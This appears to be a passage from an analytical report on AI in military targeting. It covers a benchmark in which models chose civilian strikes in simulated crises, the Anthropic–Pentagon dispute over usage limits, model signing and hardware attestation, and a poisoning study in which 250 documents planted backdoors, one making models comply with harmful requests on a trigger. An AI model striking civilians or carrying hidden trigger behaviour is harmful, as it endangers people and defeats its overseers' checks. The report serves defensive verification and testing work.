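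The result for the better model is the biggest problem for a force that changes models often, because a test of the model alone would show half as many errors even though the number of wrong targets stayed the same. Testers have to measure the staff and the model together, and do so again after an update, because people may adjust their habits to the new version. They can plant known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the staff find.

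A second signature helps only if the second person looks at different evidence. For the school, that could have meant comparing the database entry with a recent satellite image rather than just rereading the entry.

### A benchmark of models' targeting choices

Another way to assess a model is to test what it chooses without human involvement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world. The models played nations and chose from a catalogue of actions over many turns. The study measured how often they struck civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. It also scored how much civilian harm they accepted, using a simulated version of the casualty values in military doctrine.

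All three models broke the law of war's rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and had an average harm score of 28.4, compared with 0.90 strikes and a score of 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the models, the harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made them look more restrained than they were later in a crisis.

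These figures are weak evidence about Maven, because suppliers have since replaced all three models, Drinkall tested them without military adaptation, and no officer could veto their choices. He does not claim to predict how an adapted system would behave. The benchmark would also have missed the error at Minab, because a model that picks a site listed as a naval base has chosen a military target according to the information it was given.

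Llama 3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5 in the same kind of simulation. If differences of that size persist in newer models, changing the supplier changes how much civilian harm the recommended strikes would cause, even when the task, staff and screen stay the same. That is a good reason to treat a change of model in a targeting system as material until a test shows otherwise.

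### The case that these tools could reduce civilian harm

People also make serious targeting errors. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian casualties by identifying legitimate targets better than people do. According to The Western Journal, he cited an analysis that attributed about half of the American-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentification. Lynch also argues that AI could reduce civilian casualties, but says it must first become better than people at identifying hostile forces.

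Minab gives this argument some support. The playground and the new wall were visible from space for years. Software that compared old and recent images of every site on the list might well have flagged the school, and it would not have tired partway through. Commanders also have reasons to want such a tool. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted in National Herald, says they want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrong targets.

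Present systems may not meet Lynch's condition. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, though this figure is for image recognition, not Claude. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told the same publication that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

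The number of strikes also matters. If half of civilian casualties come from misidentification, a perfect identification tool would halve the casualties per strike, but total casualties would not fall if the same technology let a force carry out twice as many strikes. A tool that removed only 40 percent of misidentifications would lower casualties per strike by a fifth, and a 25 percent increase in strikes would cancel that gain. These calculations leave out the lives that faster targeting might save by shortening a war. Whether the tools reduce harm therefore depends partly on how commanders use the added speed, and a force can only find out by tracking total civilian harm as well as accuracy.

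### Safeguards proposed by CSET and IAPS

CSET addresses commanders who already have these systems. It recommends that they:

- set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, according to the risk
- train operators, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations
- certify units regularly, and share performance data with testers and data scientists
- appoint a Responsible AI Officer in each unit, on the model of existing safety officers
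- document flaws in the systems and mistakes by their users

A limit on context would have applied most directly to the false report about the ship. A commander could have allowed chatbots to summarise shipping records but not to identify nuclear material, or required a specialist to confirm any such finding. Regular certification is closest to a rolling framework, but it tests the unit on a schedule, and a new model may arrive soon after the unit passes.

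In the IAPS memo on Pentagon-wide policy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems, which it currently excludes. One individual in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, the system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the system as a means of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend more research on security and reliability, matching purchasing standards, and training for commanders, technical staff and operators.

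Careful review at every stage takes many people at the pace of the first day in Iran. If there were four stages and each took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 1,000 hours of work, or about 42 people on duty at all times that day. A large headquarters could staff this if it planned ahead. Otherwise it would have to choose between fewer targets and shorter reviews, and the framework should settle in advance who makes that choice.

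A model's written explanation of its reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its answer, so the memo asks for records that are faithful as well as readable. Nobody can yet guarantee that they are faithful. A log of which documents the model retrieved, with their dates, is easier to produce and would have been more useful in both the school and ship cases.

The proposal to document incidents would require the fewest resources. The false report about the ship circulated in the spring, and the public learned of it in September because four people talked to CNN. If units had to report such cases to a shared register, an analyst elsewhere could learn within days that a chatbot had invented a nuclear cargo and stop using the same version for similar work.

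## The Anthropic dispute and the supplier's power over a military model

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for two purposes. The war with Iran began the next day, and US forces used Claude to rank targets in it. The lawsuits over this dispute have put on record how much a supplier can control once a military has its model.

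### How the negotiations failed

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security work. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

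When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January memorandum then required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the two threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

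Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced the ban in social media posts, and Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that called the company a hostile party. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

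### Two laws and two rulings

The designation used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces much of the difference to the wording of the statutes:

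| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Harmful to Anthropic's case | Harmless |
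| Position in early December 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands |

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that the second statute also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and no decision was known in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases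 are weak support for a forecast.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but a contractor has to remove them only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the interview.

### The Pentagon's case

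Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use that Anthropic ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports. But the Pentagon objects to a company deciding where the limits lie. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that an official who answers to the president and the public must judge whether a mission crosses those limits. It adds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case.

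Michael declared to the courts that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its usage limits. If so, the arrangement would be useless to an officer with seconds to decide, and it would give a company employee a say in an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

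The courts also read other incidents differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Steptoe, the D.C. majority took this as a claim that the operation would breach the terms of use. Lin wrote that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or morality, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection. The majority also cited Claude's refusals to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those researchers were using a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic later helped to fix the problem. But the majority's fear that a model could refuse a task during an operation and people could die is reasonable for any model trained to refuse some requests.

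The Pentagon's case is weakest on technical control. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported a similar claim in May, that the company might "pull the plug" over its ideological views. But Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a deployed copy of Claude Gov or see what users ask it. Its two limits existed only in the contract, so it could not have enforced them technically. The government eventually dropped the claim about tampering after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

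Any developer may train a refusal into its model, by accident or on purpose, even if it has agreed to accept all lawful uses. The government conceded to the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A contract clause accepting all lawful uses gives the government a legal remedy after a mission has failed, but only testing can find the refusal beforehand.

### Anthropic's case

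Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information on Americans than the user intended. He wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the department ran its operations. A developer knows things a customer doesn't, such as what went into training and how earlier versions failed. A use can also be lawful even if the model does it badly. Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons, regardless of whether Claude could run one.

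The company also argued that it was only declining some work. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon can choose its own vendors, so there would have been little to litigate if it had only stopped buying Claude. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity.

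The reliability argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Amodei objected to surveillance partly because existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He may well be right, but an AI developer has no special authority on that question. The reliability argument also goes out of date, because it was about the Claude of January 2026. A later version might pass tests that the January version would have failed, but a contractual ban stays in force until somebody renegotiates it.

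A rolling framework could treat a developer's warning like a truck maker's stated maximum load, which an army exceeds at its own risk. The developer would list the uses for which it considers a particular version unfit, and the risk owner could overrule the warning only in writing, with test results for that use. The developer could thus inform the decision but not veto it. This would not satisfy a company that objects on principle, but such a company could still refuse to sell.

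*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the D.C. ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also describes possible consequences for other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. This could harm safety if developers say less about their models' weaknesses because a stated limit can contribute to their exclusion. The ruling doesn't penalise developers for reporting a weakness without forbidding the use, but a cautious company lawyer may not want to rely on that distinction.

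### The terms of the other suppliers

The Pentagon had approved eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks by 1 May, so it had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI and Google have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in some form, because his memorandum makes it compulsory.

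The companies that accepted that clause don't necessarily have the same contracts. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. An article in The Information claimed to publish a memorandum that Amodei sent to his staff that day, and Lin's order describes it. OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in the memorandum as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, so his remark is poor evidence of whether the layer works, but it does suggest that OpenAI's terms contained some kind of safeguard besides the clause.

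If that layer is a filter that OpenAI runs, OpenAI could have more power over a mission than Anthropic ever had, because it could block a request when an officer needs the answer. Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If the government runs the filter, OpenAI has no such power. Google's terms have not come before a court as Anthropic's have. To compare the suppliers, a buyer would need to know who can change each model's filters, who holds the logs, whose servers the model runs on, and how long an old version stays available.

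### NSPM-11's rule on interference

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, provides that no company or adversary may disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Adversaries will ignore this, so the clause's mention of them amounts to an instruction to agencies to secure their systems. For companies, it mainly constrains what they do after delivery. A usage policy leaves the software working, and a refusal trained in before delivery is not a modification. Anthropic's two limits might therefore have complied with the clause, which is why the Pentagon also needs terms allowing "any lawful use".

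**Contracts.** A contract should define "materially". A supplier can alter a model's behaviour by changing the model itself, the standing instructions sent with every request, the filters, the tools the model may call, or the cap on use. The contract should list all of these, set a notice period and name the official who approves changes. It should also bar the supplier from suspending the service over an alleged breach during an operation, and leave the dispute until afterwards. The supplier could still decline to renew, provided the force has enough time to install and test a replacement.

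**Updates.** Under this clause, a military supplier needs approval to change its model, whereas suppliers of commercial online services can make changes without asking each customer. Waiting a month for approval would leave a newly discovered security hole open, so an emergency route could let an official approve the repair within hours and order the full tests later. A supplier also disables an old version by retiring it, so the government needs the right to keep running the version it has approved. Hegseth's 30-day target makes proper review harder, and an approval is of little use if nobody has had time to compare the two versions.

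When a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can change it and the user may not notice, so the user has to trust the supplier to follow the clause. Claude Gov's arrangement was safer. Anthropic handed over a fixed copy, which it could replace only by training and delivering a new model. The government still had to trust the companies that ran the servers, and it had to install any improvement itself. A unit using a fixed copy also still needs its own way to check which version it is running.

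### Decision sovereignty

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the supplier's power through system design. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's capacity to keep control of which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models and reviewers, which model version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval. A person may approve every action and still lack this control if the supplier's model has already determined which options they see.

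They describe five ways in which a supplier can influence decisions without any formal authority:

- It builds refusals and limits into the model or its terms.
- Its updates change the recommendations or the kinds of error.
- It can withdraw the service or raise the price, and the threat alone gives it bargaining power.
- It keeps back information that an investigator would need to explain an output.
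- Staff gradually adapt their own habits to what the model will and won't do.

None of these requires bad intent. Wei and Shu propose putting the models under a layer of software that the state owns. This layer chooses a model for each task, applies the state's limits, sends doubtful cases to people and logs the model version. Models return their results in a common format, and no output can trigger an action by itself. A buyer would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

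The Pentagon would probably have struggled with that test in February. It gave its components 180 days to remove Claude, and used the model in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. But the government, not Anthropic, ended the supply. Wei and Shu list only threats that start with the supplier, whereas a force may also lose a model because its own political leaders ban it. Replaceability helps in both cases, but it helps less when one developer is ahead of the rest, because a common format can't provide an equivalent to the leading model. In the spring, for example, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its cyber model Mythos while the designation was before the courts.

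The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It publicly outlines a proprietary design, the Energetic Paradigm, but its two authors withhold the mechanisms, so nobody else can check that it works. Two practical objections seem more serious. First, a state that owns the controlling layer will often pay a contractor to build it, as the Pentagon pays Palantir for Maven, and may end up dependent on that contractor instead of the model's supplier. Second, the proposal settles who sets the limits without improving them, since a government that wants no restrictions beyond the law could write its own layer that way.

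### What to retest when one model replaces another

A common format lets the software accept a new model's output, but that output may not mean the same thing as the old model's. Suppose that in the hypothetical brigade, whose model reads patrol reports and lists enemy vehicles, the state-owned layer forwards only entries to which the model assigns at least 90 percent confidence. With the old model, 90 percent of the forwarded entries are correct. The new model is more overconfident, and only 75 percent are correct. Out of 1,000 forwarded entries, the number of wrong ones rises from 100 to 250, but the software reports no fault because the entries are still in the correct format.

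For Claude, the cloud providers and the Pentagon already tested each new model before approving it, by giving it realistic requests and comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's. A full replacement would need more than that:

| Part of the system | Does the old evidence still hold? | Test after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Data format and logging | Mostly | Check that every field arrives and the log shows the new version |
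| Accuracy on the task | No | Repeat the trials on reports with known answers |
| Confidence threshold | No | Compare stated confidence with actual results and reset the threshold |
| Refusals | No | Try every approved task and a sample of prohibited ones |
| Resistance to deception | No | Plant hidden instructions and false reports |
| The staff's checking | Partly | Plant errors and count how many the staff find |
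| Fallback | Partly | Switch the model off without warning and time the recovery |

The test of refusals also has to check for refusals that the new model no longer makes. If the old model declined to propose targets beside hospitals, officers may have come to rely on that without anyone writing it down. A replacement that answers every request would remove this safeguard, and testing only approved tasks would not reveal the loss. Wei and Shu's design is most useful here because a rule in the state's own layer stays in place when the model changes.

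Keeping a model replaceable also takes more testing than the paper suggests, because an untested spare is of little use. A force that used a main model and a spare for each of 50 tasks, and received new versions of both every three months, would have to run 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 rounds of tests a year. It could keep a second supplier's model ready only for tasks where an interruption would endanger lives, and use the last approved version of the main model as the spare for the rest. That version has already passed its tests and would protect against a bad update, but not against a ban like the one on Anthropic, which applied to every version of Claude.

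## How a unit can verify which model it is running

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested, so a unit that relies on them has to know that it is running that version. The name on the screen is not enough to confirm this, because a technician may have installed last month's files by mistake, the supplier may have changed the model behind the same name, or an intruder may have altered it. Programmers have long had reliable ways to check files, and an open standard published in 2025 applies them to AI models. These checks work well for a force that holds the model's files, but much less well for one that reaches the model through a supplier's interface.

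Suppose a laboratory delivers a fixed copy of a language model to the hypothetical brigade whose staff use one to read patrol reports. Six steps link the laboratory to the officer who reads the output:

| Step | Who or what does it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the files | Laboratory | The exact contents of each file | Who made the files |
| Sign the list of hashes | Laboratory | Who released the files, and that they have not changed since | Whether the model behaves well |
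| Write an AI bill of materials | Laboratory and contractors | What they declare the system is built from | Whether the declaration is true and complete |
| Verify on delivery | Brigade's technicians | The files on the disk match the signed list | Which files the server loads later |
| Attest what is loaded | Server's processor | Which software and model the machine loaded | Whether the model suits the task |
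| Log the version with each output | Server | Which version produced an answer | Whether the answer was right |

### Hashing the files and signing the list

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from the contents of a file. A common method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whatever the size of the file. The same contents always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Changing "hello" to "Hello", for example, changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. A technician who has the correct hash can therefore check a model of several hundred gigabytes by hashing it and comparing the two codes.

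But an intruder who can replace the model on a server can probably also replace the hash displayed beside it. To guard against this, the laboratory can add a digital signature to the hash, using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and an intruder without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes this check.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) combines hashes and signatures. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it treats a model as one bundle:

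1. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the configuration, and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest, so that nobody can change one line of it unnoticed.
4. It saves the result as a separate file that travels with the model.

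A single file holds both the manifest and its signature, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, so a technician needs to keep only that file with the weights.

### How the check catches one altered file

When the model arrives, the brigade's technicians run the verification program. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a free tool that signs models this way, the program first checks that the signature is valid. It then hashes the delivered files again and compares them with the signed list. With invented hashes, the comparison might look like this:

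| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the brigade's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Match |
| Tokenizer | b204… | b204… | Match |
| Weights, part 1 | 19fa… | 19fa… | Match |
| Weights, part 2 | e83d… | 5a60… | No match |

The signature is valid, but verification fails because the second part of the weights differs from what the laboratory signed. The failure does not show who changed the file or whether the change matters, since a damaged disk and sabotage give the same result. The brigade should not load the model in either case.

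An intruder could try to hide the change by writing 5a60 into the manifest, but the laboratory's signature covers the old manifest, so the signature check would fail. The intruder could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid but from the wrong signer, so the technicians have to specify whose signature they accept. *Signature verification*, IBM's instructions for its Granite models, gives users the exact company address that should appear as the signer. IBM's command also skips some housekeeping files that are not part of the model. This is harmless as long as the server never loads anything from those files, so somebody should review the list of skipped files.

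An older version of the same model would pass all of these checks. It carries the laboratory's genuine signature and its hashes match its own manifest, even if the brigade approved a newer version. Maruseac and colleagues listed the model version among the details they hoped to add to the format later. In the meantime, the official who approves a model can include the hash of its manifest in the approval, and technicians can check the delivery against that hash as well as the supplier's key. This takes almost no extra work and would tie the approval to an exact set of files.

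The standard is still young. Maruseac and colleagues called it ready for adoption, but the tool's October 2025 release was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. These catalogues mainly serve people who download models, so a force using a closed frontier model would have to write a requirement for a signed model into its contract.

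### Who holds the keys

A laboratory can sign a model with a long-lasting key, with a certificate from its own or its customer's certificate authority, or without managing a key. Sigstore offers the last option as a public service. A developer logs in through an identity provider and receives a short-lived credential for signing. Sigstore records the signing in an append-only public log, which the laboratory can monitor for signatures it did not make.

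The public service is poorly suited to classified networks because developers log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. But the tool also works with a private copy of the service, with ordinary military certificates, and with a hardware device that holds the private key. A force could require two signatures, so that an intruder would need to steal both keys. The laboratory's signature would show where the files came from, and the signature from the force's own testing office would show that it had approved them.

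### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists, in machine-readable form, the models, versions, datasets and software from which a system is built. A valid signature on the files does not provide this information. The developer ralphbean, discussing how these records should fit together, distinguishes the bill of materials from a signature, which shows integrity and authenticity, and from build provenance, which describes how the model was made. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, similarly separates claims about a model's integrity from claims about the process that produced it.

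The brigade's list might contain the base model and its hash, the patrol reports a contractor used to adapt the model, the program that runs it, and the database of vehicle types it consults. If someone discovers a flaw in that program, headquarters can search the lists and find every affected unit within minutes. Without the lists, headquarters would have to ask each unit, and many would not know whether they were using the program.

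The weakness of a bill of materials is that the supplier writes it, and a signature proves who wrote it but not that it is complete. Because so much training data is undisclosed, the entry for a frontier model's datasets may be little more than a name. ralphbean also raises the unresolved question of whether the model's signature should include the hashes of these other records. If it does not, someone could attach an old bill of materials to a new model and both signatures would still pass. A force could prevent this by putting the hash of the model's manifest in the bill of materials and checking that it matches the manifest supplied with the model.

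### Attesting what the server has loaded

Checking the files on a disk does not establish what is in the server's memory. An administrator may point the server at the wrong folder. An intruder who controls the operating system could even make the verification program report success. Attestation moves the check into hardware. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that the machine's own administrator cannot read or alter. A typical check runs as follows:

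1. A separate computer sends the server a random number.
2. The processor hashes the program inside the sealed area, and that program hashes the model as it loads.
3. The processor signs these hashes and the random number with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip.
4. The separate computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording from last week.

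*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of ways to audit hosted models, rates this method as the most robust protection against substitution by software. According to the study, the method requires known hashes for the model and the software that runs it, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software. A supplier can publish a hash without revealing the weights, so keeping the weights secret is a poor reason not to publish one.

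The brigade would still have to trust the chip's maker, and an enemy who captures the server may be able to attack the hardware directly. Older field computers may lack the hardware. The attestation also covers only what engineers decided to measure. If the standing instructions sent with every request are outside the measured software, someone can change the model's behaviour without changing any hash.

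Researchers are also working on mathematical proofs that a particular computation ran correctly, which would remove the need to trust a chip. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes this approach for hosted models and tries to protect the supplier's secrets and limit the added computing. Producing such proofs has usually taken far more computing than producing the answers they check, so attestation is more realistic for a unit in the field.

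### Logging the version with each answer

The server should automatically record the manifest hash from the latest attestation with every answer, along with the time, the task and the documents the model consulted. A hash from an attestation is much better evidence of which model is running than a version name an administrator typed into a settings file. The server should also send a copy of each record to a second machine, because an intruder who controls the server could rewrite the records stored there.

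Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, a Pentagon playbook for programmers, recommends logging prompts, outputs and agent actions, and being able to return to an earlier version. Intelligence staff need these practices at least as much as programmers do. After the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, investigators could have used such a log to find everyone who had asked the same model version similar questions.

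### Verifying without a connection

The signature file contains the material needed to check the signature, so a unit that already holds the keys it trusts can verify a model without a communications link. But without a link, the unit may not learn promptly that a key has been revoked. Suppose thieves copy a laboratory's private key on the 1st of the month, the laboratory revokes it on the 4th, and a brigade under jamming receives the revocation on the 20th. For 16 days after the revocation, the brigade's computers would accept a malicious model signed with the stolen key.

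Headquarters can close most of this gap by signing a list of approved manifest hashes and sending it out before the operation. The malicious model would carry a valid signature, but its hash would not be on the list. Headquarters' own signing key then becomes the most important secret, but it is a single key that the force controls and can keep in a guarded device.

Headquarters also has to decide what a unit does when its revocation list is old. If a unit must stop using every model once the list is ten days old, an enemy can shut the models down by jamming the link for ten days. It seems better for the unit to refuse new models but keep running the one it verified before it lost contact. Each approval can carry an expiry date, which the unit can enforce without a link as long as nobody tampers with its clock. The date limits how long the unit runs a genuine model that headquarters has since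 found faulty.

When contact returns, the technicians need the date of the theft as well as the date of the revocation. They can then search the log for models they accepted between those dates and for decisions that relied on those models. A model signed before the theft may still be sound, but an intruder can put a false date beside a signature. A record from an independent log would show when the signature was made.

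### A signed model can still hide a backdoor

A laboratory may unknowingly sign a compromised model. In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful documents where a laboratory will collect them for training. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The laboratory then hashes and signs the trained model correctly, so every later check passes.

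In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Larger models received more training data, in the proportion that researchers consider efficient, and the team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they trained three models each with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents.

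The harmless backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

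These results suggest that larger models are easier to poison, because their larger training sets give an attacker more places to insert the same small number of documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and when it adapted finished models with a smaller set of examples. In the adapted models, the trigger caused compliance with harmful requests that the model otherwise refused.

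The study does not show that anyone has poisoned a military model. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simpler effect than, say, leaving one type of vehicle off a list. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and laboratories train their models extensively after the first stage. The results on adapting finished models may matter more to a force, since its contractors would adapt a model with a small dataset that few people review. But the force can control that data by recording who supplied each document, hashing the approved set and limiting who may add to it.

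Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor, because the model can answer correctly on thousands of patrol reports if none of them contains the trigger. Comparing its output with that of another laboratory's model could help, since the two might disagree when the trigger appears. However, both laboratories may have collected the same poisoned web pages, so agreement is only moderate reassurance.

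### When the model is behind a supplier's interface

A unit that sends its questions to a supplier's servers has no files to hash. It receives only text and whatever model name the supplier's software returns. If the model runs in a government cloud, the cloud's operators can hash the files and provide attestation for the unit. If it runs on the supplier's own machines, the supplier has to provide attestation, or an auditor has to infer which model it is from its answers.

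*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined commercial services that resell access to well-known models and found one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. The Pentagon is less exposed to this kind of fraud because it deals with the major laboratories directly, but a subcontractor that bought cheap access might not be. The 2026 defence authorization act restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and a subcontractor could break that rule without knowing it.

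Two experiments published in 2026 show how far an auditor can get with answers alone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch a service that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the genuine model and uses it to calculate how surprising each returned answer is. A token is a short piece of text, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives it. An answer's score is

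*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

An honest service may use settings that make all its answers somewhat more or less predictable, so the method first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce. The method was tested on 143,955 responses from honest services and substitutes.

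*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses obscure factual questions instead. The questions are chosen to be hard enough that different models give different answers, but the genuine model must answer them the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. On such questions, four reference models repeated their own earlier answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, while other models matched those answers 44 to 79 percent of the time. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions, and the genuine model's answers differ from its recorded ones on at most 15 percent of them. A service with 18 differences would pass, because that could easily be chance, but one with 30 would fail.

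| | *API-TAIL* | KBF |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | The genuine model's weights | Access to the supplier's official service |
| False alarms | At most 6.9 percent of audits at any of 26 honest services | None in 16 checks |
| Substitution of every request | Not the main test | Caught all 155 cases |
| Substitution of some requests | With 10 percent replaced, caught at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings | With 15 percent replaced, caught 95 percent of the time in simulations |
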